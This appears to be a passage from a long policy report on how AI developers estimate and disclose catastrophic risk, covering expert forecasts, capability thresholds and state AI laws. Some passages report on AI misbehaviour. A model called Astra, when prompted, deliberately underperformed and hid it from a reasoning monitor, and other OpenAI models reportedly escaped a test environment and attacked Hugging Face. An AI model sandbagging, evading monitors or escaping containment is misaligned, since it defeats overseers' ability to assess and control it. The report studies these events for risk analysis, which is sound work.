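Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks, which gave a better estimate. They estimate that the success rate on a typical task of this kind is 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They give about an 85 percent probability that AI helps at all. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits their published figures well, the probability that AI at least doubles the success rate is about 13 percent.

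Suppose a company sets its threshold at a doubling. Anna, who says yes only when the probability is above 50 percent, would say that the models had not crossed it, while Ben, who says yes above 5 percent, would say that they had. The trial can't settle their disagreement, though a bigger one might. But readers would learn more from the 13 percent probability than from either verdict, and the company could have calculated it from results it already had.

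The estimate applies only to these tasks and to models from mid-2025. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so real attempts would be harder. But 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, so people with more practice might get more help from them.

### Did the trial change anyone's mind?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

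| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and had the least accurate median forecasts, although with only 17 of them this could be chance.

These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help, whereas forecasters of AI progress have mostly underestimated how well models would score on tests. A risk estimate depends on both quantities, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Correcting only the test-score forecasts would make the estimate too high.

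The same group's median forecast for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent, and the answers became noticeably less spread out.

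That convergence could mean that people had learned something or that they had moved towards the crowd. When they predicted the AI group's success rate in a 2026 repeat of the trial, the middle half of their answers fell between 6 and 7.5 percent. But people can agree closely on a best guess that is still very uncertain. If the true rate is 7 percent, chance alone would typically move the result in a group of 77 by about 3 points either way.

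### Ten experts and three ways to combine them

Suppose ten experts estimate the yearly probability of a 100-billion-dollar catastrophe. Nine say 0.1 percent and one says 20 percent. A company that wants one number has to choose how to combine the estimates.

The mean adds up the answers and divides by ten. The median is the middle answer. The company can also pool the odds, which means converting each probability $p_i$ into odds, multiplying the odds together and taking the $n$th root for $n$ experts:

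$$\frac{p_{\text{pooled}}}{1-p_{\text{pooled}}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

A safeguard that costs 400 million dollars would avert 80 percent of the harm, so its break-even probability is 0.5 percent.

| Method | Combined estimate | Expected harm averted | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1% | $1.7 billion | Yes |
| Pooled odds | 0.17% | $139 million | No |
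| Median | 0.1% | $80 million | No |

The median would be the same if the worried expert had said 99 percent. That is an advantage if the expert misread the question, as some Anthropic staff did in the survey about Opus 4.6, but a serious fault if the expert knows something the others don't. The mean has the opposite weakness, because 96 percent of it comes from one expert's estimate. Using the mean makes sense if the company thinks each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right.

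Pooled odds give the minority some weight, but a very confident sceptic can distort them. If nine experts say 1 percent and a tenth says one in a billion, the pooled estimate is 0.2 percent, while the mean is 0.9 percent and the median 1 percent. If any expert answers zero, the pooled estimate is zero.

Real groups also have to choose how to combine their members' estimates. Three members of Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, gave probabilities of 10, 2 and 0.8 percent for an unintentional biological or chemical disaster. The group combined them with a geometric mean, which works much like pooled odds, and published 2.6 percent. The ordinary mean would have been 4.3 percent. Samotsvety also published the three answers, so readers can combine them differently.

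Combining forecasts usually improves them. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But that result comes mostly from ordinary questions, where an extreme answer is often a mistake, so it gives little reason to ignore the one person in ten who is worried about a catastrophe.

Even a full probability distribution can lose the disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked at the institute's regular panel and found that about half the variation in its forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. In symbols, for an outcome $X$ and an expert $E$,

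$$\text{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(X \mid E)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid E])$$

If a company published one typical expert's distribution, the published range would reflect that expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts. If the two contributed equally to the total variance, the range would be about 30 percent too narrow. Averaging all the experts' distributions includes both.

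### What a wide range is good for

The outbreak forecasts are about as uncertain as published estimates get, but they can still settle some decisions. Suppose an outbreak would cost a trillion dollars and some measure would halve its probability. If the measure costs 10 million dollars a year, it breaks even at a probability of 0.002 percent, so at least three quarters of the forecasters should want it. If it costs 10 billion, it breaks even at 2 percent, and at least three quarters should reject it. If it costs 1 billion, it breaks even at 0.2 percent, and the forecasters would be split.

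The reply to the charge of false precision therefore holds for cheap safeguards and very expensive ones. For those in between, a wide probability range doesn't settle what to do, but it lets a board see that the decision is a judgement call, which the board couldn't see from a pass-fail verdict based on the same evidence.

The critics are right that a single number can look too precise. Reporting "0.3 percent" implies that the institute can tell 0.3 from 0.1, when a quarter of its forecasters said 0.005 percent or less. The critics also have reason to worry that people will quote the middle of a range and forget the rest. A distributional report makes the range harder to leave out, because the range is part of its main finding.

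A company might also make its range so wide that nothing could prove it wrong. A forecast of 0 to 100 percent is honest but useless. Publishing estimates is worthwhile only if someone later checks them, and estimates for the most important events are the hardest to check.

### Calibration without catastrophes

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Rain forecasts can be checked this way, but forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked directly because none has ever happened. Even a yearly estimate of 1 percent wouldn't look clearly too high until about 300 years had passed without a catastrophe, and by then the technology would be completely different.

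Scoring rules have the same difficulty. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe happens this year, a forecast of 0.1 percent scores 0.000001 and one of 2 percent scores 0.0004. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent for the Mathematical Olympiad scores 0.95 because the event happened, and that single error would outweigh centuries of yearly differences between the two catastrophe forecasts.

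Identifying people who forecast well in the short run and trusting their views on catastrophe hasn't worked so far. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial put the outbreak risk slightly lower than the whole group did, at 0.18 percent compared with 0.3 percent. But their middle answers still ranged from 0.01 to 0.7 percent, so choosing the best forecasters did little to narrow the disagreement.

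AI forecasters have the same limitation. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute found that the best AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters on its benchmark. A developer could use these systems to get cheap forecasts for every new model. The forecasts would help with questions that will be answered soon, but nobody could check the systems' estimates of tail probabilities either.

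Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. The median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050 at 62 percent, and thought such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come before the end of 2035 as after. That implies roughly a 30 percent chance by the end of 2035. Within a decade, people could therefore test the part of an exceedance curve that covers smaller losses, but they would still have to guess how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. Where there is no precedent, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes such guesses by using rates from comparable events.

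Even a forecast of a visible event needs exact wording. The panel's median expert gave a 25 percent chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the question covered only first releases, and these models were already public.

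AI developers will find calibration most practical for $c$, the chance that the current model has a dangerous ability, and $g$, the chance that the next one will gain it, because staff forecasts of these would produce a track record within a few years. There would be no such record for $h$, the chance of a catastrophe once a model has the ability. A company can only ask people to explain their estimates of $h$, check that these fit their other answers, and publish them separately so that a good record on $c$ and $g$ doesn't make $h$ look better supported than it is.

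## Whether the form of reporting changes what companies do

No developer has published a full risk distribution before deciding whether to release a model, so nobody can compare how companies behave with and without one. But since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have made several expensive decisions because of capability thresholds. Those decisions give some idea of what a pass-fail verdict can lead a company to do, and of what published probabilities would have added.

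### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it judged that the model was well below its threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. However, the model did better than earlier ones on some related tasks. Anthropic decided to put stronger safeguards on its next top model whether or not that model needed them, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

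The next top model was Claude Opus 4, released that May. It clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried. Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but announced that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger safeguards and applied them as a precaution.

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that came out alongside Opus 4, had improved less, so Anthropic released it with only the ordinary safeguards.

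For Opus 4, Anthropic added filters, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block those that could help with weapons. The filters covered only biological weapons at first, and Anthropic expected them to need only a moderate amount of extra computing. It paid outsiders to report ways around them. It also put in place more than 100 security controls against thieves who don't work for a state. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so that stealing them would take long enough for somebody to notice.

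Publishing probabilities probably wouldn't have changed this decision. The safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, so even someone who thought crossing the threshold was unlikely should have wanted them.

The probabilities would have been more useful later. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it didn't say how sure it would have to be. Nine months later, it still couldn't show whether the risk was high or low. If Anthropic had published a probability of 30 percent in May and 35 percent in February, readers would have known that a long laboratory trial had barely changed its view. If the figure had fallen to 1 percent, they could have asked whether the filters were still worth keeping.

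### A precaution that became permanent

OpenAI made a similar decision about biological risk that summer. In June 2025 it said its models were approaching the High threshold and that it planned stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having reached that threshold, although OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

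A High rating is also easier for OpenAI to accept than a Critical one. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

More than a year later, OpenAI was still unsure. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it concluded from four tests that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology. OpenAI trains its models to refuse many such questions, so it also calculates a cautious upper estimate by counting each refusal as correct.

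| Test | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Troubleshooting published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four tests if refusals count as correct, and two if they don't. OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests in the table because models may now score too high on them for the results to be informative. The other two give conflicting results. A precautionary yes is reasonable on this evidence. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change the conclusion, but without a starting probability, nobody outside the company can work out how strong the new evidence would have to be to change it.

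OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four tests for that level, and the company concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. But the cut-offs are uncertain. For three of the tests, OpenAI described choosing a cut-off as "difficult" and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It published the cut-offs but not the experts' answers, so readers can't tell whether several experts thought a lower score was already dangerous.

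A "no" on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also depends on the model doing its best in testing. OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing this on purpose. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When the testers only mentioned the monitor, Astra didn't hide anything, and nobody has shown that it underperforms unprompted. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform. A report that gave probabilities would need to account for the chance of undetected underperformance in every "no".

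### What the Astra verdict set in motion

OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cyber security and told the public within a day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

But the threshold was only part of the reason OpenAI slowed down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the doubts about Astra and an incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. Based on OpenAI's statements, most of the steps can be separated by what came just before them.

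| Event | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, July | Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its systems |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical, 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools |
| "Meets" Critical, 1 September | Announced that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first |

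The two-week training pause, probably the most striking of these steps, followed an accident, so OpenAI might have paused even without a threshold. A company with the same threshold and no accident might have done less. The effect of the verdict itself is clearer in the rules for Astra, because OpenAI applied its strictest security to that model by name and linked the extra monitoring to the finding of 7 August.

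OpenAI's initial doubt seems to have mattered more than its growing confidence. On 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra met the threshold, it restarted the large training run it had been holding back. By then the new requirements for training were in place. Treating the threshold as met, as a precaution, had already triggered most of what a definite finding would have required.

The evidence behind the final rating was fairly detailed. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, the model also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on them.

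Outside testers reported more finely graded results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular broke down success rates by difficulty for tests on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If a future model solved the Elite challenges, readers would see the change in Irregular's results but not in OpenAI's verdict, which would still be "Critical".

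A risk distribution would have been most useful for deciding whether to release Astra. OpenAI said its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but didn't say how much risk remained. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at that refusal rate, if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

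Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's other filters and monitors should stop some of the requests that Astra fails to refuse. To turn the refusal rate into a probability of severe harm, OpenAI would have to estimate how many attackers would try, how persistent they would be and how often all the safeguards would fail together. Its board may have seen such estimates, but the public did not. OpenAI did warn that the safeguards could interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

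### The AI Security Institute's test

The best outside support for the Astra verdict came on 1 December, 89 days after the release. The UK government's AI Security Institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. It said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

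GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The Clopper–Pearson interval for its true success rate is about 74 to 100 percent, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore good evidence of the models' abilities, which the threshold covers, but weak evidence of how much harm the public version will do.

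The institute also published figures useful for estimating harm. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about 50 dollars, and its median cost was 168 dollars. If the safeguards failed, price would hardly limit the number of attempts. The Critical rating would be the same if each run cost a million dollars, although far fewer criminals could afford one.

Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". That forecast is too vague to score. If the institute had published a probability that a model would succeed by the end of 2026, people could now judge how far to trust its next forecast.

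A plain test result can still prompt action without any estimate of harm. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now. Anthropic had hoped its biology threshold would have this kind of effect on governments. The cyber result was probably more persuasive because it was so clear. Every completed run by the two Astra models succeeded, and every attempt by the older model failed.

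### The pressure to say no

OpenAI judged that Astra had reached a capability threshold even though meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic had expected much greater disruption. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds for weapons and automated research within two years. People generally understood its old policy to require security against state-backed thieves once that happened. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

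Karnofsky has said that when Anthropic was judging its models against the thresholds, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that they lacked the relevant abilities and that the company's safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had those abilities could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he thought a pause by one company would do little for the public. But he doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

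Karnofsky's account deserves some weight, because companies rarely admit that their safety findings are under commercial pressure. But he led the rewrite that removed the burdensome requirements, so the pressure is also one of his arguments for it. His assurance about the judgements themselves is much weaker evidence than his report of the pressure, because people often don't notice when pressure skews their judgement.

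After the February 2026 rewrite removed the threat of a pause, Anthropic still found that Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, in both cases on unclear evidence. This is an indirect check on whether the threat had been producing false noes, since if it had, Anthropic might have been expected to say yes more readily afterward. The findings fit Karnofsky's view that the earlier calls were reasonable, but they also fit the view that a yes remained embarrassing or commercially awkward even without a pause.

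The pressure can come from rivals too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its work, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Neither company stopped development. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called the norm of slowing down "fragile" and noted that there was no referee.

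### What the thresholds did produce

Karnofsky also credits thresholds with producing real safeguards. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with biological weapons without a policy very like its old one. Researchers prioritized the filters meant to prevent this largely because the policy called for them. The filters then had to work in the company's products and on partners' platforms, at a bearable cost and without annoying too many customers. That took help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

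Karnofsky is less sure that the effort was worth it. The security goal produced mixed results, partly because staff interpreted it differently. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others assumed an easier standard. He also worries that the focus on protecting the weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general. A threshold can change what a whole company works on, but it directs that work towards a goal that may have been written two years earlier.

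Karnofsky concluded that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He thought the old policy worked mostly because everyone knew that leadership had publicly backed a goal, and much less because of the threat of a pause. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grades its progress, on the theory that the prospect of embarrassment will be enough to make it pursue them.

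Having to explain its safeguards in writing seems in itself to have affected what Anthropic did. For Opus 4, the company wrote a report explaining why its safeguards were adequate. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This is some evidence in favor of written risk reports, but the effect has limits, since the filters were still off for contractors for eleven months.

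### When the safeguards became too expensive

Companies kept to their verdicts when they could afford the required safeguards, and the policies came under strain when they couldn't.

| Decision | What a yes required | Burden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology, 2025 | Filters, and security against non-state thieves | "Reasonable costs", according to Anthropic | Precautionary yes, with the filters still promised |
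| OpenAI, biology, 2025 | Adequate safeguards before release | No figure published | Precautionary yes, still in force in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, cyber, 2026 | Adequate safeguards during development too | Delays, and about 20% more computing for monitored work | Yes, then release within a month and a rewrite of the framework |
| Anthropic, higher levels, by 2026 | Security against states | Possibly a pause of years | The company dropped the requirement before declaring that any model had crossed |

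Astra is the most informative case in the table. OpenAI adopted the safeguards even though they were expensive, which counts in favour of thresholds. But it could finish enough of the work to release the model within a month, and nobody knows whether it would have respected the threshold result if adequate protection had taken two years. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework doesn't settle the question either, because the new version could be stricter. OpenAI says it wants an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework.

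Announcing that a model has reached a threshold may also benefit a company commercially. Customers learn that the model is exceptionally capable, and many of them want a strong model to defend their own systems. That might help explain why a company would announce a Critical rating more willingly in cyber security than in biological weapons, where the rating would attract few customers.

Four decisions by two companies can't prove that the cost of safeguards influenced the verdicts. The more expensive safeguards belong to the higher thresholds, where the evidence is often harder to interpret, so ambiguity could explain some of the pattern. Cost also doesn't explain why Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated research, because reaching it would have required little more than the sabotage report that Anthropic published anyway.

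### Whether numbers would bend too

People who want published probabilities can argue that much of the pressure to understate the probability comes from the cut-off. Suppose a company must pause, at a cost of 10 billion dollars, if it puts the chance that its model has crossed a capability threshold above 50 percent. An assessor who believes the chance is 52 percent can save the company the whole amount by writing 49. If spending on safeguards instead rose by 100 million dollars for each percentage point, the same understatement would save only 300 million.

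If spending rose gradually with the estimated probability, the temptation to understate it would be smaller but more widespread, because every assessor could save the company money by reporting a slightly lower number. Under a 50 percent cut-off, an assessor who believes the probability is 20 percent has no reason to lie.

Estimates with many inputs are especially easy to bias. Suppose an unbiased calculation multiplies five quantities and gives a 3 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the company's limit is 2 percent. If the analysts choose a value 10 percent lower for each quantity, the result falls to about 1.8 percent. Each choice would look reasonable to a reviewer, because nobody knows the inputs to within 10 percent.

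An advantage of numerical estimates is that outsiders can check their accuracy. Suppose a company gives each of ten models a 10 percent chance of having crossed a threshold, and four turn out to have crossed it. If the estimates were accurate, there would be only about a 1.3 percent chance of at least four crossings. If the company had instead reported that none of the ten had crossed, four mistakes would also look bad, but it could say that each had been a close call.

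Companies' estimates can be scored only if someone eventually finds out which models had crossed the threshold. The institute's test of Astra gave strong supporting evidence within three months, but after nine months the company itself still didn't know whether Opus 4 had crossed. Shaded estimates would therefore be easiest to catch in cyber security, where tests give clear answers, and much harder in biology or when the estimate is of the chance of a catastrophe.

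Publishing each assessor's estimate separately would make it somewhat harder for managers to influence the result. A manager can influence a committee's choice of word in one meeting, but would have to persuade 16 assessors one by one to change their anonymous percentages.

Removing the automatic consequences, as Anthropic did, reduces the pressure more directly, but then nobody has to act on a bad finding. At both companies, the people who decide what to do about a finding are also responsible for the cost of a delay.

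## What laws and proposed rules ask developers to report

Lawmakers can reduce this conflict of interest by making companies show their findings to people who would not bear the losses from a delay. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does this to some extent, as do California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in effect from 1 January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315.

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
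|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Full version to the regulator, summary to the public | Published | Published "in detail" | Published |
| Verdict | Whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable | Whatever the company's own framework produces | Same as California | Same as California |
| Estimate of harm | Required, but words are enough | Not required | Not required, though a state office can add reporting duties | Not required |
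| Maximum probability of catastrophe | None | None | None | None |
| Outside check | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Company describes its own use of third parties | Same as California | Yearly audit from 2028 |

### An estimate that can be one word

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring a risk distribution. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each serious risk. They can give a full probability distribution, a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate", so Anthropic's "low" and "very low" would probably qualify.

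The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it may develop, release or use the model only if it is. It decides by comparing the model with risk tiers it set in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they can also include estimates of risk. The company also chooses how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that setting the tiers in advance stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. But a company can still revise its framework between releases, as long as it records what changed and why.

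The Code requires companies to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin has to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, for safeguards that fail, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which gives companies a reason to track how accurate their past judgements were. The Code doesn't specify how big the margin should be, so if a tier begins at a test score of 50, one company could act at 45 and another at 25.

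Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. Anna and Ben disagreed on this question, and none of the three state laws requires companies to answer it. A company can give a probability distribution, but a range of dates is enough, and people with very different forecasts could all accept "between 2027 and 2031".

The EU's AI Office gets the company's report on each model, with only the redactions that national security laws require. The report includes all the relevant test results, the risk with and without safeguards, and the conditions under which the company's reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. The public gets only a summary, and only when one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

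The Code doesn't require companies to report disagreement among their experts, so even the AI Office might not learn of it. One of the Code's signs of a healthy risk culture is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and the same survey could also ask them for probability estimates.

### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

The state laws define a catastrophe by the amount of harm. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

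Anna and Ben's exceedance curves show how little this definition reveals about the worst outcomes. They agree on the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people, but disagree about whether one could kill a million. A company could tell the state how likely it thinks harm above the legal line is without saying whether it thinks an attack could kill a million people.

The definition also leaves out some dangers companies track. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, but it covers cyber attacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". It may therefore exclude an attack in which a criminal closely directs the model. It doesn't list automated AI research, although it does cover a model that escapes its developer's control.

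Under all three laws, large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they set capability thresholds, but they choose the thresholds themselves. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A California State Assembly committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

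The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one. A company that breaks its own framework also violates the law. The law's main duties apply to companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, so even for the smallest of them, the penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and bad publicity would probably worry them more.

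### What a developer can leave unsaid

A company could meet the states' requirement to summarise its assessments with a statement like this invented one: "We tested the model against our thresholds for biological weapons and cyber attacks. It did not reach them. An outside organisation took part in the tests." The company wouldn't have to say how sure its assessors were, how much their estimates differed, how bad the worst outcome could be or when the next model might cross a threshold.

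All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It would be hard to prove that "the risk is low" is false when nobody has defined "low". If a company published "between 0.1 and 0.5 percent" while its own records contained estimates of up to 20 percent, a prosecutor would have some evidence that the statement was misleading.

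Companies can also redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. Such redactions can remove a lot of evidence, as they did in a voluntary review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers had extensive access to the company and could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind that uncertainty.

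New York could expand its reporting requirements most easily, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules for the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could propose that companies submit their assessors' individual estimates, which wouldn't require a new law. Companies already have to send the office regular confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so they could report sensitive numbers the same way.

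### What Illinois's auditors will check

The three state laws follow the same template, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls independent audits the most notable addition in Illinois. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of California's bill would also have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

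Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have access to the unredacted documents. They can't have a financial interest in the company or pay that depends on the audit's result. The auditors report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

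The auditors don't have to judge how dangerous the models are. If a framework requires ten attempts at a test and the company made only six, they should notice. But if the company made all ten and set its threshold far too high, they could still find that it complied.

### Common limits for every company

Because each company chooses its own thresholds, two companies can obey these laws and still reach opposite verdicts on equally capable models. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which a company with a weak threshold releases its models sooner and claims to be as careful as its rivals. They propose a common minimum threshold for each danger and a shared way to measure it. Companies could adopt stricter thresholds. Auditors could use the minimums now, and a regulator could enforce them later.

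For cyber attacks, the minimum would be the completed network attack. For automated research, assessors would choose a measure of AI progress, work out its past trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. Anterola and colleagues think this already covers what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe in their thresholds.

Common minimums would be an improvement because a yes from one company would mean the same as a yes from another, but they wouldn't show the range of beliefs behind a verdict. Some of that range might become visible when experts set the minimums, since Anterola and colleagues want to replace their own illustrative inputs with estimates from expert elicitation. If each expert's figures were public, readers could see how much the threshold depended on disputed assumptions, but they still wouldn't know what a company's staff thought about the next model.

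OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another kind of common limit in November 2026. Each company would commit not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss and other measures until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

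oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, lists them. Loss doesn't capture what a model learns in later training. Companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. A limit on loss could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, and this might be more dangerous. The table shows how badly loss can track ability.

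| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same as 3.5 | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

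These measures have an advantage over a verdict, because people can watch a model approach the limit, as they could with the step counts in the network attack test. They would give Anna and Ben the same data to forecast from, but they wouldn't reveal either forecast. The companies would also need to agree on when their monitoring was good enough to go past a limit, which is another yes-or-no question people could disagree about.

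### Anthropic's proposal for a law

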